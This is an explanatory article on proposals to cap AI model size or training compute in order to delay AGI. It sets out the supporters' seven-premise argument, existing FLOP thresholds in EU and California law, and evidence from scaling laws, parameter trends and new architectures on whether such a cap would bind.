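# Capping the Size of AI Models to Delay AGI

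## Model size, compute and the argument for a cap

A cap on model size is a proposed legal limit on how large an AI model may be, or on how much computing may be used to train one. Supporters want it to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Many of them expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans, to follow soon after. They argue that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control, and that a cap would give people more time to learn how.

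"Size" has more than one meaning in these proposals. A parameter cap would ban models with more than a set number of adjustable internal numbers. A training-compute cap would ban training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. An R&D compute cap would limit the computing a developer uses to improve its models by any means, including experiments, AI research agents and final training runs. The same model can be allowed under one of these caps and prohibited under another.

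### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size in the narrow sense. Training text is split into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. During training, a program uses the model to predict each next token, compares the prediction with the real token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The token count measures the amount of training data, and text used twice counts twice.

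Together these two counts fix most of the cost of training, which engineers measure in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. In a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the model. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for training compute C, parameters N and tokens D:

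C ≈ 6 × N × D

In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model on the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The second model has less than a sixth of the parameters but took 1.7 times the compute. A cap on parameters would therefore restrict the first model before the second, while a cap on training compute would restrict the second model first.

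The same total can also be calculated without knowing the model's design, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed in use. The Commission's figures for the H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, are a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, with half of that speed in use. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. This method matters for enforcement because an inspector may find it easier to count chips than to examine a company's model.

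What counts toward a model's training compute is partly a legal choice. For the largest models, the European Commission counts both initial training and fine-tuning. It also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even if the data is discarded, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100. It excludes evaluations, exploratory research that only informs the researchers, and the training of a parent model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). An R&D compute cap would cover much of what the Commission excludes.

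A cap on compute also has to define how operations are counted. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes a stricter rule in *Article II* of its draft treaty, which uses either the raw count or the equivalent number of operations in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

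### Post-training, inference and better methods

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in AI models increasingly come from post-training, the further training and refinement that follows the initial training run, though larger initial runs still help. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results and adjusts its parameters accordingly.

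Running a finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. It comes to roughly two operations per parameter per token, because there is no backward pass. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model above, an answer with 10,000 tokens of working takes around a billionth of the compute used in training. Because each answer takes so little, developers have been able to improve answers after training by letting a model write out intermediate steps before it replies. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this on complex reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science. A cap on training compute would not restrict most of this inference compute.

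Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods and data that reach the same capability with less compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by the campaigner Andrea Miotti, defines an algorithmic improvement more broadly, as any technique that makes AI more capable or saves computing, data, time or money. Researchers often combine growth in compute and algorithmic progress in one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained. If new methods need a quarter of the compute that older ones did, a run of 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the older methods. A cap written in FLOP limits training compute, but effective compute keeps rising as methods improve.

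### Reporting thresholds in existing law

Two laws already set thresholds in FLOP, but neither limits the size of the models a company may train. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and they class it as a model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

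California SB 53 (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It too allows training above the threshold, but developers of these models must publish a report with each new one. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

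A cap needs a more accurate number than a reporting threshold does. A reporting threshold set too low makes some companies file needless paperwork. A cap set too low stops harmless work, and one set too high lets somebody lawfully build the system it was meant to prevent. EU lawmakers expected even their reporting threshold to change. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's stated reasoning, calls it an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and supplemented with tests of what models can do.

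### Proposals to forbid larger models

The public argument for a limit took shape in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Its early signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and it eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The letter gave no figure in parameters or FLOP, but it quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and said that point had come.

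Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thought a six-month pause was far too short. AI had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea to the systems of 2023, and he judged that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the years to offset more efficient algorithms. They would also track every AI chip sold and be willing, as a last resort, to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike.

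That last clause divided even readers who shared the worry. One of them argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that massively raising the risk of nuclear war is worth it for somebody who puts the chance of doom above 99 per cent, which the reader took to be Yudkowsky's view. The reader's own estimate was below 20 per cent, and they called the plan "absolutely insane" at that level.

In October 2023, ahead of a British summit on AI safety, Miotti's *Taking control* proposed a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti described as around the size of ChatGPT. Only a single international institution could develop AI above this threshold, in a secure facility. Miotti also proposed a lower "danger threshold" but gave no figure for it. Between the two thresholds, developers could proceed only after showing regulators positive evidence of safety, while work below the danger threshold would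 continue as before.

Miotti set the cap low because he thought AGI might be close. He cited GPT-4's high scores in professional exams and a 1998 projection by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s. He expected the institution to revise the cap as methods improved. One model on the European Commission's list has only a billion parameters and took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about two thirds of what Miotti would allow.

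The campaign group PauseAI combined several measures. In its proposal of October 2024, PauseAI (2024) would forbid the training of a general AI system, unless its safety can be guaranteed, if the system meets any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developers can expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

Of the first two limits, developers would usually reach the one on compute first. A dense model with the full trillion parameters could train on only about 1.7 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 FLOP, roughly half as many tokens as the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model was trained on. The third limit was the hardest to apply, and four months later PauseAI (2025) replaced it with a score of 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. Both versions would also require an international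 agency's approval for new training runs above a much lower size, for which the group suggests a billion parameters.

Later proposals differ in what they would restrict. The post *Cap Model Size* would limit parameters, while researchers at MIRI have drafted an international agreement based on limits on training compute. In its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The statement sets no limit on parameters or compute.

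### The argument in seven premises

These proposals set different limits for different lengths of time, but they share an argument with seven premises. The first four concern whether a cap could keep AI below AGI, and the other three concern whether keeping it there would do any good. Several of the premises are matters of degree, since a cap that fails to prevent AGI might still delay it.

1. AGI needs a larger model than the limit allows. "Larger" here refers to whatever quantity the law restricts. Supporters do not have to believe that size is enough to produce AGI, only that AGI will not arrive without it.

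2. Some measurable quantity can be limited so that models stay below AGI. Regulators have to be able to count it, preferably before a training run ends, and it has to track capability closely enough that a model under the limit is reliably a model short of AGI. The candidates are parameters, training compute, R&D compute and scores on tests.

3. The limit still binds as methods improve. Yudkowsky's answer was to keep lowering the ceiling. PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, and so suggests restricting the publication of new training methods and slowing the improvement of chips.

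4. Nobody who matters can get around it. That means anyone with the chips and the skill to build AGI, which could include a company working in secret, a government that has signed the agreement, or one that has refused to.

5. It slows progress by a useful amount. The comparison is with the date at which AGI would have arrived without a cap, and what counts as useful depends on the job to be done in the meantime. The signatories of the pause letter asked for six months or more. Yudkowsky had something like thirty years in mind.

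6. The time is not lost when the limit ends. Chips, methods and unreleased models may pile up unused while a cap is in force, a build-up known as an overhang. If developers can put all of it to work at once, a ten-year cap may delay AGI by much less than ten years.

7. The time is worth its cost. On one side are the safety research and the institutions that people could build during the delay. On the other are the benefits of more capable AI that arrive later or never, the burden of monitoring the world's computing, and the dangers of enforcing a ban against a state that resists it.

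## Does AGI need a larger model than today's?

The claim that AGI needs a larger model than today's can mean three things. It could mean that the first AGI will be larger than any current model because developers will find it easiest to build that way. It could mean that no possible method would fit AGI into a model of today's size. Or it could mean that nobody will find a way to build AGI under the size limit while the cap lasts.

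The case for a cap depends on the claim that no one will be able to build AGI below the size limit while the cap is in force. A forecast that the first AGI will be large is not enough, because a company that would have built a large AGI may respond to the law by building a smaller one somewhat later. The cap would then delay AGI only by the time between the two. Supporters don't have to prove that small AGI will never be possible. If researchers find a way to run AGI on a laptop in 2070, a cap that expires in 2040 will still have worked.

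The claim is also easier to defend when the limit is lower. The forum post *Cap Model Size for AI Safety* suggests a couple of hundred billion parameters, well below the largest models now in use. A supporter of that limit can concede that AGI might fit into today's largest models, which a supporter of a limit at today's largest size could not do. The post also argues that a low limit would sacrifice little, because returns to intelligence diminish and an AI with an IQ of 150 could do almost every human task, except perhaps scientific research. But an AI that does almost every human task is close to the definition of AGI, so the cap would have failed if a model under the limit could reach that level.

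### Comparisons with the brain

The simplest argument that AGI needs a larger model compares the number of synapses in the human brain with the number of parameters in today's models. Learning changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, much as training changes parameters. The researcher Joe Carlsmith put the number of synapses in a human brain at 10^14 to 10^15. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that Li (2026) tested for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, has 1.6 × 10^12 parameters. If one synapse corresponds to one parameter, the brain is roughly 60 to 600 times larger than that model.

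Counting the brain's activity gives a different answer. Carlsmith assumed that each synapse passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, or 10^13 to 10^15 for the whole brain. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks the upper end is too cautious. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he treats 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound for running an AGI. A single RTX 4090, a gaming card of the time, comes close to that bound, and an H100 exceeds it about tenfold.

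By this measure, today's models are already as large as a brain. A dense model with a trillion parameters needs about two trillion operations per token, so at 10^14 operations a second it could produce 50 tokens a second, several times faster than people talk.

Byrnes explains the gap between the two counts by arguing that the number of synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Each synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so the brain may need a thousand synapses to use one piece of information in a thousand calculations. Several neighbouring synapses may also work together as one connection. Dividing 10^14 synapses by 100 to 1,000 gives 10^11 to 10^12, or a hundred billion to a trillion parameters.

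Readers of the post raised objections about hardware. One put the real requirement at 10^17 FLOP per second, because most synapses are silent at any moment and graphics chips are efficient only when they multiply dense blocks of numbers. A computer engineer who works on AI chips thought memory would run out first. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 68 terabytes, or roughly 960 data-centre chips and perhaps $50 million of equipment. Byrnes replied that a programmer need not copy the brain neuron by neuron. The engineer also pointed out that even $50 million is little to a large AI company.

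The other objection is that Byrnes assumed the answer. Part of the estimate assumes that 2022 language models already held the information that some brain regions hold, but whether they held enough of it is the point in dispute. Byrnes conceded that reasonable people could disagree.

Most of the post is about the compute needed to run an AGI once it exists, and it doesn't settle how much would be needed to create the first one. Byrnes's introduction mentions the view that the earliest AGIs will barely reach human level on the world's biggest clusters, however efficient later ones become. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes defends an older scenario in which a small team reaches superintelligence with very little compute, after a breakthrough that takes AI beyond present methods. Nobody has made that breakthrough, so the argument is strong against the claim that AGI must always be large, but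 weak against a cap that lasts only a few years.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* is the best-known attempt to forecast when AGI will arrive using comparisons with the brain. Cotra made several guesses about how much training compute AGI would need. Some started from the brain's computing power and varied the length of the tasks the AI had to learn to plan. Another was based on all the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history. Cotra averaged the guesses, weighting them by plausibility, and then estimated when growing budgets, cheaper chips and better methods would together make that much compute available. The central estimate was the early 2050s.

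The February 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the structure of Cotra's model held up. Compute drove progress, and Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30 per cent a year, while later estimates have efficiency tripling each year. When the analyst John Crox put measured values into a successor to Cotra's model, its forecast date moved to 2030.

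Cotra's method supports the forecast that the first AGI will take far more training compute than GPT-3 did. It gives less support to a fixed limit, because in Cotra's forecasting model the training compute needed for AGI falls every year as methods improve. Also, the anchors measure training compute, which a developer can increase without adding parameters.

### How much a parameter can store

A stronger reason to think that size matters is that a model has to keep the facts it knows in its parameters, and each parameter can hold only so much. Li cites two measurements of this limit, about 2 and about 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At those rates, a model with 200 billion parameters can store between 50 and 90 gigabytes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro can store between 400 and 720. Li also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata,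 the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia.

Li tested whether better methods have loosened this limit, using about 1,300 questions on facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year a little-known museum opened or the field of an obscure computer scientist. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero.

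Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) rechecked the first version of the paper in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found serious faults in its scoring and questions, but factual recall at a given size still stayed flat in every test they ran. They compared models from the same company and the same family, dropped the models Li had used to sort the questions by difficulty, and changed the scoring rule.

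A model that has to know a great deal therefore has a minimum size, but AGI may not need to know that much. Skilled people don't memorize the founding years of museums, and a model with a search engine can look them up. Anyone defending a cap on the basis of this minimum would have to show that AGI needs some knowledge that can't be looked up. Li's test does not measure such knowledge, for example the background familiarity that tells an expert which fact to look for.

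### Parameter counts since GPT-3

The parameter counts of frontier language models rose along with capability until 2023, then fell sharply while capability kept rising, which suggests that capability does not depend on the number of parameters. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) traces this fall, which followed a thousandfold increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and a further tenfold increase to GPT-4.

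| Model | Year | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | published |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | published |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | outside estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Erdil's estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Erdil's estimate |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | published |
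| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | about 1 trillion | published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | published |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 1.5 to 15 trillion | Li's estimate |

Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, inferred the sizes of closed models from their speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil combined these figures with calculations of how fast chips can serve such requests and estimated that GPT-4o had about an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, though the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Open models of the time, whose sizes are public, provide similar evidence. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, outscored the original GPT-4 on a broad index of benchmarks.

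Erdil gives mostly economic reasons for the fall. A company pays for training once but pays to run the model every time somebody uses it, so when demand surged after ChatGPT, it became cheaper overall to train a smaller model on more text. Companies also used large models to train small ones, and research on scaling showed that earlier developers had used too much of their compute on parameters and too little on data. Cheap tokens became even more valuable when models began to write out long chains of reasoning. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the contest over parameter counts to the old race for faster processor clock speeds.

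This does not mean that size stopped helping. Erdil expected sizes to grow again, giving an 80 per cent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil argued that if a large and a small model have the same budget for running, the large one should gain more as that budget rises, because a small model may lose track of a long task or miss complex patterns. The open models of 2026 fit Erdil's forecast, though they have only returned to about the size of GPT-4. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) describes a count by the analyst firm Omdia, in which the parameter counts of frontier models have grown by only about 5 per cent a year since 2021. That figure depends heavily on the starting point, as the increase from GPT-3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro is ninefold.

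The best closed models matter most here, but their sizes are unknown. OpenAI first withheld a model's parameter count with GPT-4, and the leading American labs do not publish theirs today. Li tried to estimate model sizes from how many questions about obscure facts each model answers correctly. The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. After Sturb and LawrenceC removed ambiguous questions and corrected the scoring, the estimate fell to 1.5 trillion, with a range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The revised paper estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

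The estimates also don't distinguish between a model that doesn't know an answer and one that declines to give it. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has about 1.3 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.8 has 236 billion, and attributes the drop to the newer model declining more questions. Li's table doesn't extend to OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4, so the sizes of the strongest models of late 2026 are guesswork.

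Even the top of Li's range for any closed model, about 17 trillion parameters, is less than a hundred times the size of GPT-3. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which compounds to more than 15,000-fold over six years. The premise that AGI needs more training compute therefore has much better support from this record than the premise that it needs more parameters.

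### The densing law

In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues tried to measure how fast small models catch up with large ones. They defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

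To work out the effective size, they first trained six small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve for how the error in predicting correct answers falls as models grow. Then they used larger, fully trained models to fit a second curve from that error to scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Using both curves in reverse, they could convert a model's score into the number of parameters a reference model would need to match it. They applied this to 29 open models released since early 2023 and drew a line through the highest densities at each date. Along that line, density doubled about every 3.3 months.

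An independent comparison gives nearly the same rate. Scientific American reports that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU, one of the five benchmarks, had 540 billion parameters, and that by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could do it. That is a 142-fold reduction, or one halving every three to four months.

The rate is weaker evidence about AGI than it seems. Much of the gain in density came from training small models for longer. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. This replaces parameters with training compute, so it would not help a developer whose compute is also capped. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models to the benchmarks or let test questions leak into the training data, which inflates the scores. The curve used to estimate effective size also extends far beyond the tiny reference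 models it is based on. Some of the researchers work for ModelBest, which develops the MiniCPM models, and one of those models is among the densest in the study.

The densest models were also small, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, was among the best open models of its day but had a lower density. The law therefore describes how quickly small models reach a level that larger ones have already passed, and does not show that the most capable model of any year could have been half the size three months later. The trend also cannot continue for long, because if density doubled every 95 days for ten years, a model with about three parameters would match one with a trillion today.

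Li found that open models of a fixed size gained about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science reasoning, but did not improve at recalling obscure facts. Sturb and LawrenceC criticize the densing law more harshly than Li does, objecting that it doesn't correct for confounds, but they agree that models of a given size have improved at procedural tasks, often dramatically. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that open models that run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If reasoning is the ability that AI still needs to reach AGI, a size cap that limits factual recall would do little to delay it.

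### Better use of existing models

A developer can also improve a model without changing its size. Epoch AI tracks the leading models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. Some of the reasoning models may also be larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this training. But the difference is hard to explain by size alone, because model sizes had recently fallen.

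The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development slowed, has analysed a rule that would stop companies from training models that predict text better than today's (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build still smarter AIs despite the rule. They have not tested this judgement by experiment, and they say it is unclear how far further progress in post-training depends on better pretraining. But they support the rule, so they have no motive to make it look weak.

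Companies are still improving pretraining, the first stage of training. According to Larsen and colleagues, a graph published by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows the error of pretrained models falling much faster over the past year or so. Better data, more compute, better methods and larger models could all contribute to that, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes without knowing the models' parameter counts.

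Recent progress makes it harder to argue that AGI needs a larger model than today's. In February 2026, an Astral Codex Ten post described models as about to reach tasks that take a person a full day, and they now often finish software tasks of that length or longer. The same post cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI will need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own improvement. That gap is large, but developers got this far with models that may be no bigger than GPT-4, and nothing in the record suggests that closing the rest requires more parameters. A cap at today's largest size would still allow the models that Larsen and colleagues think may be sufficient for AGI.

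The case for a cap at 200 billion parameters is stronger at first, because it would forbid many of the most capable models so far. How long this advantage would last is uncertain. DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight times that size, so the number of parameters needed to match its reasoning would have to halve three times to fit under the cap. At the rate of the densing law, that would take about ten months. If each halving took a year instead, it would take three years.

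## Limits on the number of parameters

Nearly all developers build AI models with a few shared software packages, such as the open-source library PyTorch. *Cap Model Size for AI Safety* proposes building its limit of a couple of hundred billion parameters into these packages so that they would not run anything larger, and suggests that this would make the cap strict.

One commenter doubted the post's claim that returns to intelligence diminish. Raising a model's accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts its errors from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, which matters a lot in medicine or driving. Opponents of a cap could argue that it kills people by keeping a better model off the market, and a government would need a lot of resolve to keep the cap in place.

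The same commenter pointed out that nobody knows how much a model of a given size can do, and guessed that the first models to reach some level of ability are unlikely to be within a factor of 10, or even 100, of the most efficient design possible. The densing law supports the direction of this guess but doesn't establish a factor that large. People could also get around the cap by altering open-source packages or by running a large model in pieces that each stay under the limit. Researchers might also turn to designs that have no parameter count, which the cap would not cover.

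The writer accepted many of these points but replied that winning support for a cap and enforcing it would be easier than making AI safe. This reply addresses the worry about open software better than the worry about efficiency, which even perfect enforcement would not remove.

The AI researcher François Chollet called a cap on model size "pointless" and said it "won't age well", in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted. Chollet compared it to a cap on the size of databases, though he thought that reckless uses of AI and monopolies might need regulation.

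### Taxing size instead of forbidding it

A variant called data taxation would charge developers a fee equal to the number of parameters, times the bytes of training data, times a rate that depends on the type of data. Small models would be exempt. At the rate its proposers chose, the fee for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text would be $1 billion, about 200 times their estimate of its training cost. The fee for a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents at the same rate.

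A fee works better than a cap when regulators are unsure how large AGI has to be. Suppose they set the fee for an AGI-sized model at $1 trillion, and somebody then finds a way to build AGI with half the parameters. The fee falls to $500 billion, which is still more than any company could pay. Under a cap, the same discovery could bring AGI below the limit and make it legal to build.

The proposers modelled the fee on carbon taxes. A critic thought the comparison failed because a thousand cars do a thousand times the harm of one, while most of the danger from a new level of AI comes from the first company to reach it. Since probably fewer than five companies could win a race to AGI, the critic thought it simpler to make them ask an international body for permission.

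Because the fee and training compute both grow with parameters times data, the fee is close to a tax on training compute.

### How far extra data can replace parameters

A developer barred from adding parameters can still train on more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives the standard formula for how much this helps. For the paper, a DeepMind team trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that a developer with a growing compute budget should increase parameters and data at the same rate. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, with as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla trained on four times as much data as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tests.

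The formula predicts a model's loss L, its average error in predicting the next token, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the error from having too few parameters, and the D term is the error from having too little data. More data shrinks only the D term, so a model with a capped number of parameters keeps the error from the N term no matter how much text it trains on.

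Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the published coefficients worse still. They recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the paper and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens is close to this version's recommended ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Its parameter error is 0.0323 and its data error is 0.0284, for a total loss of 1.878. If a legal cap limits the model to 200 billion parameters, the parameter error rises to 0.0566. To reach the same total loss, the developer must cut the data error to 0.0042, which takes 3.8 quadrillion tokens.

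The capped model needs about 190 times as much data as its trillion-parameter equivalent but only a fifth as many operations per token, so training it takes about 38 times as much compute. At the speed the European Commission assumes for an H100, 100,000 H100s would train the trillion-parameter model in 28 days and the capped model in nearly three years.

No amount of training data would let a model capped at 200 billion parameters match one with 2 trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens. The larger model's parameter and data errors add up to 0.0475, which is less than the capped model's parameter error alone. Among models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the largest that the capped model could match has about 1.2 trillion parameters.

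The table gives the data and compute that a 200-billion-parameter model would need, as multiples of what the larger model used.

| Model to match | Refitted coefficients | Original coefficients, unrounded |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens | 2.7 times the data, 1.4 times the compute | 1.7 times the data, 0.9 times the compute |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 189 times the data, 38 times the compute | 5.2 times the data, 1.05 times the compute |
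| 2 trillion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | impossible | 23 times the data, 2.3 times the compute |

Under the refitted coefficients, a developer can compensate for a cap at half the model size it wants with some inconvenience, but it cannot compensate for a cap at a tenth of that size. Under the original coefficients, it can compensate for every cap in the table. The refitted coefficients describe the experiments better, but they are uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

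The calculation also goes far beyond the experiments, because it assumes the capped model would train on about 19,000 tokens per parameter. Developers do exceed the recommended 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget, and that companies deliberately overtrain small models to make them cheap to run. The 600-million-parameter model on the Commission's list was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, but its total of 36 trillion tokens is about a hundredth of what the capped model would need.

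Formulas of this kind become unreliable at such ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that fits to the same Wikipedia text gave a coefficient A of either 239 or 4.26 million, depending on how widely the training runs varied the ratio of tokens to parameters. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) says the formula may overestimate the gains from very long training. If so, a capped developer would need even more data.

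The example also assumes a dense model, fixed methods and fixed data quality. Its weakest assumption is that loss can stand in for capability. With unlimited data, the capped model would have a loss of 1.874, against 1.865 for the model with 2 trillion parameters. The difference is half a per cent of the total loss, or about a fifth of the error that better models could still remove. A regulator cannot tell from the formula whether that is the difference between a useful assistant and an AGI. Post-training can also improve a model's reasoning without lowering this loss.

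### What counts as a parameter

Most frontier models no longer use all their parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network picks a few blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this design the de facto standard at the frontier. One of the models they trained, in work for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 5.7 billion parameters but uses only 568 million, called active parameters, on a given token.

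A cap therefore has to specify which number it limits. If it limits active parameters, a model with the same ten-to-one ratio could have 200 billion active and 2 trillion in total, more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. If it limits the total, developers can go back to using more of their parameters on each token, which takes more compute. *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends that governments record both numbers, with the total accurate to within 10 per cent and the active count averaged over a wide range of inputs.

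Parameters also vary in precision. Developers store them as numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits, so a model with 200 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes at 16 bits but only 100 at 4 bits. Because four 4-bit numbers fit in the space of one 16-bit number, a law that ignored precision would leave room for disputes about what counts as a single parameter.

Looped models get more out of each parameter by using it several times. Where an ordinary model passes a token through 40 different layers, a looped model might pass it through the same 10 layers four times. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used up to 7.7 trillion tokens to train two models that make four passes through their layers. The one with 1.4 billion parameters matched ordinary models of 4 billion on most benchmarks, and the one with 2.6 billion matched models of 8 billion. Looping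 did not increase the models' capacity to store facts, which stayed at about 2 bits per parameter, but it made them much better at combining facts.

Looped models save parameters but need extra compute. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured this tradeoff in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* by training 116 small models with one, two, four or eight passes through the looped layers. With r passes, each looped parameter was worth r^0.46 ordinary ones, which is nearly 2 for four passes and 2.6 for eight. A looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. Better connections between the passes raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.65.

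If those exponents held for large models, looping would remove the wall in the worked example. A fully looped model with 200 billion parameters would need 33 passes to match one with a trillion, or 12 passes at the higher exponent. It would need no extra data and 2.4 to 6.6 times the compute, compared with 38 times if the developer used extra data alone. This is a long extrapolation, because Schwethelm and colleagues tested only up to eight passes and models of about a billion parameters.

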